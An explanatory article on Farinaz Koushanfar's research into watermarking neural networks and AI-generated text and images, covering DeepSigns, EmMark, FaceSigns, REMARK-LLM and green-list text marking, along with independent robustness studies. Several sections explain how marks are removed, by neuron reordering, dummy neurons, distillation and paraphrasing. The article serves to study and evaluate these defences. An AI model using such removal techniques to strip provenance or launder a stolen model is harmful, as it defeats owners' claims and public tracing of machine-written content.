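# Farinaz Koushanfar on watermarking as a response to model theft and AI-generated content

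## Who Farinaz Koushanfar is and what she asks of a watermark

Farinaz Koushanfar is a computer engineer at the University of California San Diego. Her research group develops ways to hide ownership marks, called watermarks, in artificial intelligence (AI) models and in the text, code and other material they produce. A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately places in a model or its output and that the owner can later detect or read. The secret string of bits it carries is called its signature.

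According to her UC San Diego biography, Koushanfar holds an endowed chair in the engineering school, co-directs the university's Center for Machine-Intelligence, Computing, and Security, and works as a research scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company. She earned her doctorate at UC Berkeley and taught at Rice University for nine years before moving to San Diego in 2016. Much of her work concerns hardware security, including logic locking, which alters a chip's circuits so that the chip works properly only after its designer unlocks it. She also lists the first method for watermarking deep neural networks among her contributions, though the biography does not explain why it counts as the first.

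Koushanfar's work on watermarks began with chips. A firm that designs a circuit often passes the design to other firms for reuse or manufacture, and then has little control over what they copy. In July 2005, *Behavioral Synthesis Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*, by Koushanfar, Hong and Potkonjak, showed how to hide an author's signature inside such a design. The method works because a design problem usually has many solutions of about the same quality. For example, a designer must decide which variables go into which registers, the small stores on a chip. Variables in use at the same moment need separate registers, but otherwise the designer is fairly free. The method turns each bit of the signature into an extra rule that a certain pair of variables must not share a register, then lets ordinary design software find a solution. In the paper's worked example, 14 extra rules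 encode the characters "A7", and the circuit needs no more registers than before.

That small example proves little, because the circuit has 35 equally efficient solutions and another designer would arrive at the marked one about 2.9% of the time. Larger designs have room for more rules. For a simulated problem with 1,000 variables and 23 registers, the authors added 4,990 rules without using any more registers. An unrelated solution would satisfy any one rule with probability 1 − 1/23, and all of them with probability (1 − 1/23)^4990, or about 4.65 × 10^−97. They warn that these figures are approximations, not strict probabilities. The later work on AI also judges the strength of an owner's claim by how unlikely a coincidence would be.

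### Copied models and unlabelled content

A trained neural network, like a chip design, is expensive to make and cheap to copy. Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) base their case for *DeepSigns*, a system for marking trained models, on the computing power and proprietary data that go into a model. Koushanfar made the same case in a keynote to a workshop on information hiding, *Intellectual Property (IP) Protection for Deep Learning and Federated Learning Models* (2022). She argued that because a model costs so much to train, it counts as its owner's property, and the owner should build in protection before making it public. Such protection is possible, she said, because neural networks have far more adjustable numbers, or weights, than their task requires, which leaves space for hidden information.

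The keynote was about models, but her group also uses watermarks to address AI-generated material that circulates without any sign of where it came from, even when no theft is involved. Student essays, spam and fabricated news are the usual examples.

Zhang and Koushanfar (2024), in *Watermarking Large Language Models and the Generated Content*, describe both problems, which involve different attackers and require marks in different places. A model watermark sits in a model's weights or trained behaviour. It matters most when the weights leave the owner's control, as they do with openly released models and with models that run on phones and other devices. For this kind of watermark, Zhang and Koushanfar assume a strong attacker who has all the marked weights and knows how the marking method works, but lacks the original unmarked model, the signature, and the random seed that determined where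 the signature was placed.

A content watermark is for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company marks each response before sending it. The attacker is an ordinary user who sees only marked text and wants to pass it off as unmarked without changing its meaning.

Neither mark can replace the other. A match in the weights supports an ownership claim against whoever holds the copy, while a match in a paragraph suggests which model wrote it but doesn't show whether the paragraph is true or who is spreading it. If the company adds its content watermark in a separate step on its servers, a thief who runs the stolen weights elsewhere can leave that step out.

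ACESLab, Koushanfar's group, nonetheless addresses model theft and AI-generated content in one programme. It describes models, the hardware they run on, their outputs and even AI-made chip layouts as valuable assets that need protection. That description fits a stolen model well, but it fits a suspicious essay less well, because a teacher wants to know whether a machine wrote the essay and has no interest in who owns the machine.

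### The 2024 survey and its five criteria

Zhang and Koushanfar's October 2024 survey is the fullest statement of her views on watermarking. The rest of the published record is mainly overviews and technical papers that each present one system. One overview, *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers the group's efforts to make cryptographic tools fast enough for large models. These tools include zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Nearly all of this is joint work, and Ruisi Zhang co-wrote both the survey and the overview. One exception is the 2022 keynote, which the workshop's proceedings print as a two-paragraph abstract.

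The survey covers marks in models, marks in generated content and ways of speeding up both with specialised hardware. It mostly catalogues methods. Its comparison of text-marking techniques, for instance, uses ticks and crosses and gives no measurements. Its most useful part for understanding Koushanfar's position is a list of five things an ideal watermark should achieve. The authors took the list from REMARK-LLM, a text-marking system their group had presented a year earlier. They word it mainly for text, but it also applies fairly easily to models.

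1. Effectiveness means that the owner can extract the signature from a marked item.
2. Fidelity means that marking does not harm quality. What this requires depends on the material. Marked prose must keep its meaning and read naturally, marked code must still run, and a marked medical note must keep every drug name intact.
3. Efficiency means that inserting and reading the mark take little time and computing power.
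4. Robustness means that the signature remains readable after an attack. An attacker might swap words in a text, have another model paraphrase it, or add a second watermark on top. With a stolen model, the attacker might overwrite some weights, remove others to shrink the model, or train it further.
5. Undetectability means that an outsider who inspects a text or a model cannot tell that it carries a mark.

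No method achieves all five without trade-offs. Zhang and Koushanfar illustrate this with two schemes that mark text as the model writes it. KGW, a scheme from 2023, steers the model towards a favoured set of words, which can shift the meaning of the text. A rival called EXP has better fidelity because it preserves meaning better, but it is less efficient because it takes more computation. Koushanfar had met the same difficulty with chips. In 2005 she and her co-authors listed eight aims for a design watermark and described them as "often mutually conflicting", because a larger mark is harder to remove but also more likely to make the design worse.

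### Detection as a statistical test

Robustness also conflicts with keeping the risk of a false match low. To check a suspicious item, the owner uses a decoder to read a string of bits from it, then compares that string with the secret signature. The decoder returns bits whether or not the item carries a mark, so the owner must work out how often an unmarked item would match as closely by chance.

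If the item has no mark, each bit should match the signature half the time, like a coin toss. With a 4-bit signature, all four bits match by chance 1 time in 16. With 64 bits, a full match happens by chance about once in 2^64 (18 billion billion) tries, so an owner who finds one can safely rule out luck.

If an attacker rewrites a few sentences, some bits of the signature will come out wrong, and an owner who requires a full match will fail to detect the watermark. A robust detector therefore has to accept some errors, but each additional error it accepts makes it flag more unmarked items. With the 4-bit signature, one string matches all four bits and four strings match exactly three, so accepting three or more matching bits raises the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 16 to 5 in 16. For an n-bit signature and a detector that accepts up to t errors, the chance is the number of strings with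 t errors or fewer, divided by 2^n.

| Signature length | Errors accepted | Chance that an unmarked item matches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 bits | 1 | 5 in 16 |
| 64 bits | 0 | 1 in 2^64 |
| 64 bits | 8 | about 1 in 3.6 billion |
| 64 bits | 16 | about 1 in 26,000 |
| 128 bits | 32 | about 1 in 156 million |

Accepting 8 errors in 64 bits makes a false alarm about five billion times more likely than accepting none, though still very rare. Accepting 16 leaves little margin for some purposes. A 128-bit detector that accepts the same proportion of errors, a quarter, is several thousand times less likely to raise a false alarm, but fitting more bits into the same paragraph tends to disturb the wording more. Koushanfar and colleagues studied a version of this problem in 2005 and found that a longer signature made a coincidental match less likely but also made it more likely that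 a random change would damage some part of the mark. They therefore combined long signatures with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that the owner can recover the message when some bits are wrong.

All these figures assume that the bits decoded from unmarked items behave like coin tosses. If the decoder is biased towards certain bits, or similar texts produce similar strings, the true rate of false alarms could be much higher. Anyone who plans to rely on a detector would want to test it on many unmarked items as well as calculate the rate.

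The absence of false alarms from the five criteria is therefore a little surprising. Zhang and Koushanfar define effectiveness only as whether the owner can read a mark that is there. The 2005 article was stricter and put the probability of coincidence first among its measures. How much the omission matters depends on the use. In a dispute over one stolen model, a 1 in 26,000 chance of coincidence might be persuasive. A platform that checked a million unmarked posts a day at the same setting would wrongly flag about 39 of them. Zhang and Koushanfar expect that watermarked content may serve as legal evidence, and they call for common standards, but they do not propose an acceptable error rate.

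*SoK*, another survey from the same year (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), gives a somewhat different list of requirements. It deals with marks in content and only briefly with marks in models. It lists accurate detection and also resistance to forgery, meaning the production of a false watermark or a false claim of ownership. The coin-toss calculation doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger's match is deliberate. Zhang and Koushanfar include forgery among the attacks on model watermarks, where a thief invents a mark and claims the model as their own, but not among the attacks on content watermarks. That looks like a real gap, because one of the uses Zhao and colleagues describe is settling whether a model produced some harmful text attributed to it. If outsiders can imitate the model's mark, a match can't settle that question.

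### Watermarks and fingerprints

An ordinary watermark identifies the owner and is the same in every copy. Koushanfar uses "fingerprint" for a watermark that differs for each recipient or device, so that an owner who finds a leaked copy can tell whose it was. The 2005 article already describes fingerprinting this way for chip designs, software and documents. Zhang and Koushanfar call it a specialised subset of watermarking and explain how it works for openly released language models. The owner trains each copy on its own small set of questions and answers, and can later identify the recipient of a leaked copy by how it answers the right question.

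Bit-string fingerprints need a stricter test than a single watermark because the owner compares the item with every signature on the list. Suppose a company gives each of a million users a random 64-bit signature. If its detector accepts up to 16 errors, an unmarked text will wrongly match about 39 users on average. If it accepts only up to 8, the chance that an unmarked text matches anyone falls to about 1 in 3,600.

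## Marking trained models to prove ownership, 2018 to 2024

Koushanfar's group released its first watermark for neural networks, DeepSigns, in 2018 and published a fuller version in 2019. Her biography lists the first method for watermarking deep networks, but Rouhani and colleagues credit the first attempt to Yusuke Uchida's team, which wrote a string of bits into a network's weights in 2017. Their narrower claim is that DeepSigns was the first method to work in both white-box settings, where the owner can look inside the suspect model, and black-box settings, where the owner can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

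### How DeepSigns hides a signature

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers its neurons produce, change with every input. Rouhani and colleagues put the signature in the activations, arguing that they offer more room than the weights and that a mark there is harder to overwrite. Their method relies on the tendency of image classifiers to produce similar activations for pictures of the same class. Within a layer, each class therefore forms a cluster around its average, or centre. They encode the signature in the positions of a few of these centres.

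1. The owner secretly picks one or more classes and sets aside some of their training images, about 1% of the training data, as keys.
2. The owner draws a table of random numbers with one row for each neuron in the layer and one column for each bit of the signature. Multiplying a centre by a column gives a single number, which the owner reads as 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. In a layer with only two neurons, a centre at (2, −1) and a column (0.5, 1.5) give 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 = −0.5, so the bit is 0.
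3. The owner trains the network further, with two extra penalties, until the centres spell out the signature.

Training works by reducing a score called the loss, which normally measures only wrong answers. The first extra term keeps the chosen clusters tight and far from the others:

loss₁ = λ₁ (Σ ‖μᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² − Σ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

Here μᵢ is the centre of a chosen class, fᵢ(x) is the set of activations for an image x of that class, and μⱼ is the centre of a class the owner did not choose. The first sum shrinks as the activations get closer to their class's centre. The second sum is subtracted, so the loss falls as the centres move apart.

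The other term penalises wrong bits:

loss₂ = −λ₂ Σ [b ln G + (1 − b) ln(1 − G)]

In this formula, b is the bit the owner wants, and G is the number from step 2 after the sigmoid function has mapped it to the range from 0 to 1. In the example above, −0.5 becomes about 0.38. If the owner wants a 1, the penalty before scaling is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97, and training will shift the centre until the number from step 2 turns positive. Both λ₁ and λ₂ are set to 0.01 so that accuracy remains the main goal.

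To check a suspect model, the owner runs the key images through it, averages the activations, multiplies by the same secret table and compares the resulting bits with the signature. Rouhani and colleagues require every bit in a layer to match. They describe this as querying a remote service, but the owner would usually need access to the model's internals, because an ordinary service returns only answers, not activations.

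The black-box version uses secret inputs with chosen labels. The owner generates random images, keeps those whose activations fall in regions that few training images reach, and gives each a random label. The owner then retrains the network on these pairs mixed with ordinary data. Real images rarely land in those regions, so the random labels do little harm to accuracy. The owner starts with 20 times as many pairs as needed and keeps only those for which the marked model gives the assigned label and the original model did not.

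This mark encodes only a yes or no, rather than a string of bits. If a model sorts images into ten classes and is unrelated to the owner's, it would give the chosen answer about one time in ten. With 20 secret images, the paper's threshold works out at eight matching answers, which an unrelated model would reach about once in 2,400 tries. With a thousand classes, two matches are enough.

### What survived in the group's own tests

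Rouhani and colleagues tested DeepSigns on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and, for the black-box version only, photographs in a thousand classes (ImageNet). Watermarking barely changed accuracy. The larger of two CIFAR-10 networks rose from 91.42% to 92.02% with a signature in its activations, and the ImageNet network fell from 74.72% to 74.21% with the secret images.

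They then tried three ways of removing the marks. One was fine-tuning, or training the model further on ordinary data without the extra penalties. After up to 200 passes through the data, the signatures had no wrong bits and the owner could still detect every black-box mark. This test was mild because they used the small step size from the end of the original training. They argue that larger steps would make the stolen model less accurate.

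Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The paper reports that the marks survived the loss of 90% of the weights on MNIST and up to 99% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although a later passage gives only 80% for the larger CIFAR-10 network.

In the overwriting test, the attacker knew the method and the marked layer but not the owner's keys, and added a second watermark. This left the signatures in the activations intact. It weakened the black-box marks, and the models gave the wrong answer to between 8 and 11 of the 20 secret images on average, but the remaining matches still passed the threshold.

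Some of these perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the signature on MNIST and the smaller CIFAR-10 network was only four bits long, which an unmarked model could easily match by chance. The larger CIFAR-10 network carried a 128-bit signature, so its results are much stronger evidence.

### Fingerprints and longer messages

The group soon extended this work with DeepMarks, which writes fingerprints into a model's weights. Its main addition is protection against collusion, in which several recipients combine their copies to obscure the fingerprints. The fingerprints follow a pattern that lets the owner identify who took part.

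*BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) shows how to read a whole signature from a model's answers alone. The method sorts the classes into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To encode a 0, it takes a picture from the first group, distorts it so that the unmarked network would place it in the second, and retrains the network to place it in the first. The owner later sends the distorted pictures in order and reads one bit from each answer. Some of these pictures might also give the right bit on unmarked models, so the method generates ten times as many as it needs and discards those that do.

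### Rankings by the group and by outsiders

In *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 2018), Koushanfar's group compared DeepSigns with four rival methods and ranked it best overall. One rival cut the accuracy of the larger CIFAR-10 network from 91.42% to 77.0% and raised false alarms. Overwriting corrupted 31% to 53% of the bits in Uchida's weight watermark and none in DeepSigns.

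Uchida's mark withstood pruning slightly better than the group's own method. The DeepSigns paper reports the opposite for the same type of network, with DeepSigns surviving 80% pruning and Uchida's mark 65%. The later comparison used the requirements and three attacks that the group had set out in the DeepSigns paper, so a method designed with those attacks in mind could be expected to do well.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo ran a much broader test in *SoK: How Robust Is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2021). They tried a large set of attacks on eleven schemes, including DeepSigns, DeepMarks and BlackMarks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if the owner could no longer detect the mark and the model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. They assumed that the attacker knew which scheme the owner used, and they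 let both sides pick their best settings. They also trained 20 to 30 unmarked models per dataset so that they could set each scheme's detection threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate. That is lenient towards the watermarks, since a court would presumably want a stricter threshold, which a mark would fail after less damage.

None of the eleven schemes was robust. No single attack removed every mark on both datasets, but a combination of two did. DeepSigns was the only scheme to fail when the attacker just changed the order of the neurons in a layer, which takes almost no effort and leaves the model's answers the same. In the two-neuron example, swapping the neurons changes the centre from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), so the sum becomes 2.5 and the bit flips from 0 to 1. DeepSigns also lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than three percentage points in these tests, while the other schemes lowered it by about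 one. The group's own paper had not tried a signature in the activations on ImageNet.

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, found a related weakness in nine white-box schemes, again including DeepSigns. Their attack adds "dummy neurons" that do not affect the model's answers but change the network's shape, so most of the owners' checking programs could not run. When the researchers repaired the programs, the watermark bits they read were close to random, in most cases after the attack had increased the number of neurons by less than 5%. The DeepSigns model's accuracy was 89.94% both before and after the attack.

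These disguises can sometimes be reversed. Yan and colleagues could recover the marks when they had the original watermarked model for comparison, and an owner would normally have kept it. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that does not need the original. They feed the altered model sample inputs, look for neurons that duplicate or cancel one another, and merge or delete them throughout the network. They report that this made the marks readable again in all nine schemes. Their tests cover four kinds of image network but only the MNIST digits. The method also does not carry its corrections through attention layers, which are central to language models, so it may not transfer easily to those models. It undoes only changes that leave the model's behaviour intact, so it would not help against the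 attacks in the Waterloo study that retrain the model.

### EmMark and models on users' devices

DeepSigns requires extra training, which is expensive for a large language model. SpecMark, which the group presented in 2020 for speech-recognition models, avoids this by adding the signature after training. It treats the weights as a signal, converts them into frequencies and slightly changes the high ones. Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) found in *EmMark* that SpecMark fails on the compressed language models that run on phones and other small devices.

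Quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few levels, makes a model harder to watermark. In the 4-bit version, the formula in the EmMark paper gives whole numbers from −7 to 7. A full-precision weight can be adjusted very slightly, but a 4-bit weight can change only in whole steps, each a seventh of the largest value. With 8 bits, each step is 1/127 of the largest value. SpecMark's adjustments were too small to move any weight to the next level, so Zhang and Koushanfar recovered none of its signature at either precision.

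EmMark therefore changes weights by a full step and takes care over which ones to change. It gives each weight a score, where lower is better:

S = α |b / W| + β |max(A) / (Aᵢ − min(A))|

W is the weight and b is the signature bit, written as +1 or −1. The first part favours large weights, because moving a 5 to a 6 changes it proportionally less than moving a 1 to a 2. The second part favours weights that handle strong activations. Aᵢ is the activation strength in that part of the original full-precision model. These weights matter most to the model's quality, so a thief who scrambles them should damage the model too. The two parts count equally, and values already at either end of the scale are excluded. A secret random seed selects the final positions from a pool of 50 or 60 good candidates per bit, and the owner adds b to each selected weight. The owner reads the signature by subtracting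 the original weights from the suspect ones at the same positions.

Zhang and Koushanfar tested EmMark on two families of open models, OPT and LLaMA-2, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion weights. They recovered every bit of the signature, and quality did not measurably fall. Choosing positions at random also preserved the signature, but on 4-bit models it could make the text much worse. For OPT-2.7B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 14.61 to 27.88 with random positions and stayed at 14.61 with EmMark. Marking a layer took less than half a second on an ordinary processor.

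The attack tests used only the 4-bit OPT-2.7B. The owner still recovered over 99% of the signature after an attacker altered up to 500 random weights per layer, although about 300 changes per layer made the model useless. When an attacker who knew the method tried to target the weights likely to carry the signature, more than 95% of its bits were still readable after the attack had ruined the model.

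The paper gives the probability of a chance match as 9.09 × 10⁻¹³ for each 4-bit layer, the same as guessing 40 coin tosses correctly. But the four unmarked models in its false-alarm test matched none of the signature bits, while coin tosses would match about half. A weight that has not changed, or has changed by more than one step, counts as neither +1 nor −1. The formula therefore doesn't describe real unmarked models very well, although in these four cases it overestimated the risk of a false match.

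Zhang and Koushanfar did not test whether the mark survives pruning or fine-tuning. They argue that more pruning would break a model that is already compressed, and that the usual way of fine-tuning such models adds new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. This argument is reasonable for a casual user, but a determined thief could presumably convert the weights back to higher precision and retrain all of them. The paper gives no evidence on whether the mark would survive that.

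### The survey's case and its five attacks

In their 2024 survey, Zhang and Koushanfar want marks on open and on-device models to help owners enforce open-source licences, keep track of versions and detect malicious changes, as well as prove ownership. Detecting changes fits poorly with the rest of their programme, because a mark that survives tampering is good evidence of ownership but its presence can't show that nobody has altered the model.

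Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that marking models serves the interests of the companies that make them, while marking text brings those companies only modest benefits. They add that open-source models pose new difficulties and that companies have so far made little use of watermarks for language models in general.

The survey lists five attacks on model watermarks: overwriting weights with other values, re-watermarking, forging, fine-tuning, and pruning or other compression.

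EmMark counters forging by relying on the genuine owner's ability to reproduce the marked positions from the full-precision model, which a thief does not have. Someone must then inspect that secret material, a problem the group's later work on zero-knowledge proofs addresses.

### Distillation

The survey's list leaves out distillation, in which someone trains a new model, called the student, to produce outputs similar to another model's. The student starts with its own weights, and the training doesn't copy the small changes that make up a weight watermark. The student may also have different layers, so the owner would have no corresponding place to look for the signature.

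A black-box mark is more likely to survive because it consists of answers, but the student model would have to learn the unusual ones. DeepSigns deliberately uses inputs unlike those the model normally receives, so a student trained on normal inputs is unlikely to learn the secret answers. Using unusual inputs protects accuracy but probably makes the mark easier to lose.

The DeepSigns, BlackMarks and EmMark papers also do not include distillation in their lists of attacks. Lukas and colleagues note that the papers on DeepSigns, DeepMarks and BlackMarks do not specify whether their robustness claims cover distillation. In their own tests, training a new model on the original's answers was the most effective kind of attack against most schemes. DeepSigns and DeepMarks failed on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the attacker took a model trained for another task and trained it on the original's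 answers. BlackMarks survived that attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

Copying the ImageNet classifier in this way took about 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 to train it from scratch. The attacker also needed at least 500,000 suitable images, though not their correct labels. A copy trained from scratch on images from a different source was not accurate enough to be useful. These prices are for image classifiers in 2021 and are little help in estimating the cost of distilling a large language model today.

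A company that serves its model over the internet can limit how many queries a customer sends and watch for suspicious patterns. It has no such control over a model that runs on the user's own device, so a thief can send unlimited queries to these on-device models, whose protection is the survey's main focus.

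## Marking AI-generated content, 2022 to 2024

Someone who has only a picture or a paragraph can't check a model's weights for a watermark. Koushanfar's group worked on this problem first for photographs, then for text. In *FaceSigns*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022) put watermarks in real photographs of faces so that if someone made a deepfake from one, the damaged watermark would reveal it.

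### FaceSigns, a mark that is meant to break

FaceSigns uses a semi-fragile watermark, which survives ordinary handling such as compression or a colour filter but breaks when someone alters the face. An ownership mark, by contrast, should survive as many changes as possible.

One neural network hides 128 bits in a small image and another reads them back. During training, the researchers made two damaged copies of each marked image. One had a harmless edit, such as blurring or compression. In the other, they removed most of the mark around the eyes, nose and lips to imitate a face swap. The part of the loss that concerns the message is:

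L = L₁(s, s_b) − L₁(s, s_m)

Here s is the signature, s_b and s_m are the signatures the reader recovers from the harmless and tampered copies, and L₁ measures the difference. Training therefore rewards correct bits from the harmless copy and wrong bits from the tampered one. The researchers left real deepfake software out of training because detectors trained on particular tools tend to fail on new ones.

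In tests, FaceSigns recovered 98.4% of its watermark's bits after fairly heavy JPEG compression and at least 97.4% after three Instagram-style filters. After three face-swapping programs, it recovered 64.9%, 52.2% and 31.8% (guessing would give 50%). StegaStamp, an earlier watermark built for robustness, kept over 97% of its bits through the same swaps, so it could not have revealed that the faces had been swapped. FaceSigns separated swapped faces from harmlessly edited ones with an AUROC of 0.996 (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect).

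Neekhara and colleagues also tried copying the mark from one photograph to another, and the decoder recovered only 17.6% of the bits. They treat this as a failed attack because it is worse than guessing, but flipping every decoded bit would recover about 82% of the message. To exploit this, an attacker would need a source image carrying a trusted signature with every bit flipped, which may be hard to get.

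In practice, FaceSigns can authenticate only photographs that a participating device has marked. An unmarked photograph might be fake or come from an ordinary camera.

### Three ways to mark text

Text has less room for a watermark than an image does, and changing one word can change the meaning. Zhang and Koushanfar sort text watermarking methods into three families. Rule-based methods swap synonyms or rearrange sentences after the model has finished writing. They take little computation, but an attacker can swap the synonyms again. Inference-time methods influence each word as the model chooses it. Neural methods train a network to rewrite the finished text so that it carries a signature.

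The best-known inference-time method is KGW. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. At each step, KGW uses the previous token and a secret rule to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a new secret "green list", then adds a fixed amount δ to the scores of those tokens. The survey describes the model as choosing only green tokens, but the version the group tested merely favours them.

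Suppose γ is 0.25 and green tokens would normally have a 25% chance of coming next. Adding δ = 1 multiplies their weight by about 2.72, which raises that chance to about 47.5%. A 200-token answer would then contain about 95 green tokens instead of 50. To check a text, the owner rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens G among all T tokens, and calculates:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = (95 − 50) / √37.5 ≈ 7.3

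This z-score measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. A common threshold is 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. A 20-token answer with 10 green tokens scores 2.6, so short texts are hard to identify.

Editing weakens the mark quickly because each token also determines the list for the next one. Replacing 50 scattered tokens in the 200-token answer returns about 100 positions to chance, which lowers the expected green count to about 72 or 73 and the z-score to about 3.7.

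With a stronger bias, the watermark would survive more editing, but the text would be worse. After "The sun rises in the", a model might give "east" a 95% chance. If "east" is off the green list and every alternative is on it, a bias of δ = 1 lowers that chance to about 87%, while δ = 5 lowers it to 11%.

### REMARK-LLM

Zhang, Hussain and colleagues (2023) built *REMARK-LLM*, a neural method that watermarks finished text and so needs no access to the language model that generated it.

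1. An encoder based on T5, an open language model, turns each token into a list of numbers. The system converts the signature into the same form and adds it to every token's list.
2. A decoder uses the result to give every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position.
3. During training, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds noise and sharpens these probabilities until nearly all the weight falls on one word. This imitates choosing a word while keeping the calculation smooth enough for training to adjust it.
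4. Another network, the extractor, learns to read the signature from the result, including after random deletions, insertions and replacements.

The loss gives equal weight to keeping the original wording and recovering the right bits. The researchers also hid half the input tokens during training, which made the network more likely to change words. In use, the system produces several rewrites and keeps the one from which the extractor recovers the most bits.

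The extractor recovered 89% to 96% of an 8-bit signature from 80-token passages, depending on the dataset, but only about 75% of a 16-bit one. With 640 tokens, it recovered 94% to 96% of a 64-bit signature, while AWT, an earlier neural method, recovered 62% to 68%. On unmarked text, the extractor matched almost exactly half the bits, as expected by chance.

These results are good enough to show that a mark is present, but reading an exact message is harder. If each bit is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all 64 bits are correct in only about 4% of texts. An owner who wanted the signature to encode a user's number would need error-correcting codes.

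Zhang and colleagues measured text quality mainly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. REMARK-LLM scored 0.85 to 0.91 with 64-bit signatures, and they describe the results as readable and faithful. But individual sentences can evidently go wrong even when the average score is high. In their own examples, which carry only 8 bits each, "During inflation, the universe expands" became "During time, the universe expands", and "quotienting out by a suitable ideal", from a mathematics abstract, became the meaningless "particle out ideal".

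The team then attacked the marked texts and measured how well each method still separated them from unmarked ones.

| Attack | REMARK-LLM AUROC | KGW AUROC | AWT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting 6% of words | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Adding 6% more words | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrasing with T5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Adding a second watermark | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Replacing words with synonyms left REMARK-LLM with an AUROC of 0.88. An AUROC of 0.90 means that a marked text outscores an unmarked one 90% of the time, not that 90% of texts are classified correctly, as the paper interprets it. A detector set to raise very few false alarms could miss far more than 10% of marked texts. The paraphrasing test was also fairly mild, because the researchers accepted a paraphrase only if its BERTScore against the marked text was above 0.85 and excluded rewriting by people.

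To test undetectability, they trained three classifiers to tell marked from unmarked text. All three had 50% accuracy and an F1 score of zero, which means they labeled every text unmarked. Classifiers often do this when training has failed, so the result is weak evidence that a determined attacker would also fail to detect the watermark.

### Tuning the green list

Koushanfar also helped to improve the rival approach. She and Ruisi Zhang co-wrote *Token-Specific Watermarking with Enhanced Detectability and Semantic Coherence for Large Language Models* (Huo, Somayajula and colleagues, 2024), which kept the green list but let γ and δ vary from token to token. Two small networks set both values based on the previous token. They are trained to produce a high z-score and text similar in meaning to the unmarked version, with updates chosen to improve both together.

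The networks learned to weaken the mark after adjectives and words like "the", where a noun usually has to follow, and to strengthen it after punctuation, where the model has more choice of next word. The detector uses the same network to recover each token's γ and replaces γT in the formula with the sum of these values.

On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the method gave a better balance of detection and similarity than KGW. Without retraining, the same networks also beat KGW on LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion weights. They also did better than KGW on paraphrased text. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the strong marks around punctuation, since paraphrasers often leave punctuation in place.

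In one comparison, the method detected every marked text with no false alarms. But the team set the threshold just high enough to exclude all 500 human-written texts in the test set, so the zero false alarm rate applies only to those texts. A new human-written text would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of scoring higher than all of them.

### Does the trained-network family deserve full marks?

In their 2024 survey, Zhang and Koushanfar rate neural watermarking methods, including REMARK-LLM, as meeting all five of their criteria. They rate rule-based methods as failing on robustness, and inference-time methods as failing on fidelity and efficiency. These ratings first appeared in the REMARK-LLM paper, where AWT alone represented neural methods. That paper's attack tests do not support the ratings well. AWT was rated robust despite AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.70 in those tests, and KGW withstood three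 of the four attacks in the paper's table better than REMARK-LLM did.

The failing grade for fidelity rests on an uneven comparison. REMARK-LLM rewrote an existing passage, and the researchers compared the result with the original. For KGW, they gave OPT-2.7B the first 40 tokens, let it write a new continuation, and compared that with the original, which in some datasets came from ChatGPT. Two good continuations can differ a great deal, and a small model will write differently from ChatGPT even without a watermark. KGW's low BERTScore of about 0.6 is therefore not due only to its watermark. The watermark probably did lower the score somewhat, because EXP, another inference-time method, scored about 0.8 with the same model.

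EXP also illustrates the problem with similarity scores. It uses a secret key to make choices the model would normally make at random, while keeping each possible answer as likely as before. Zhao and colleagues call such a method distortion-free. In tests by Huo and colleagues, a version of EXP scored 0.68 for similarity, below the 0.71 of their own method. Since EXP doesn't change how likely each answer is, its score must mostly reflect ordinary variation between answers.

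The guarantee of distortion-free methods covers only a single answer, so a pattern could still emerge across many. A stricter class of methods, which Zhao and colleagues call undetectable, makes marked and unmarked models computationally indistinguishable to anyone without the key, however many questions they ask. The first such scheme for language models fails when someone substitutes words. A later design tolerates a fixed proportion of substitutions, but when Zhao and colleagues wrote, nobody had turned it into a practical system for text.

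The survey's verdict on efficiency is right for EXP but doubtful for KGW. Huo and colleagues measured 3.22 seconds to generate 200 tokens without a watermark, 3.83 with KGW and 24.7 with their version of EXP, which also took 155 seconds to detect. They describe neural methods, including REMARK-LLM, as the ones that need a lot of computation. In the earlier REMARK-LLM paper, KGW added 2.36 seconds to 80 tokens, while REMARK-LLM added 1.21. Zhang and Koushanfar co-wrote both papers, and the survey follows the REMARK-LLM result. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) agree with Huo and colleagues that adjusting token scores usually adds little work, and warn that rewriting finished text adds delay and shifts its meaning.

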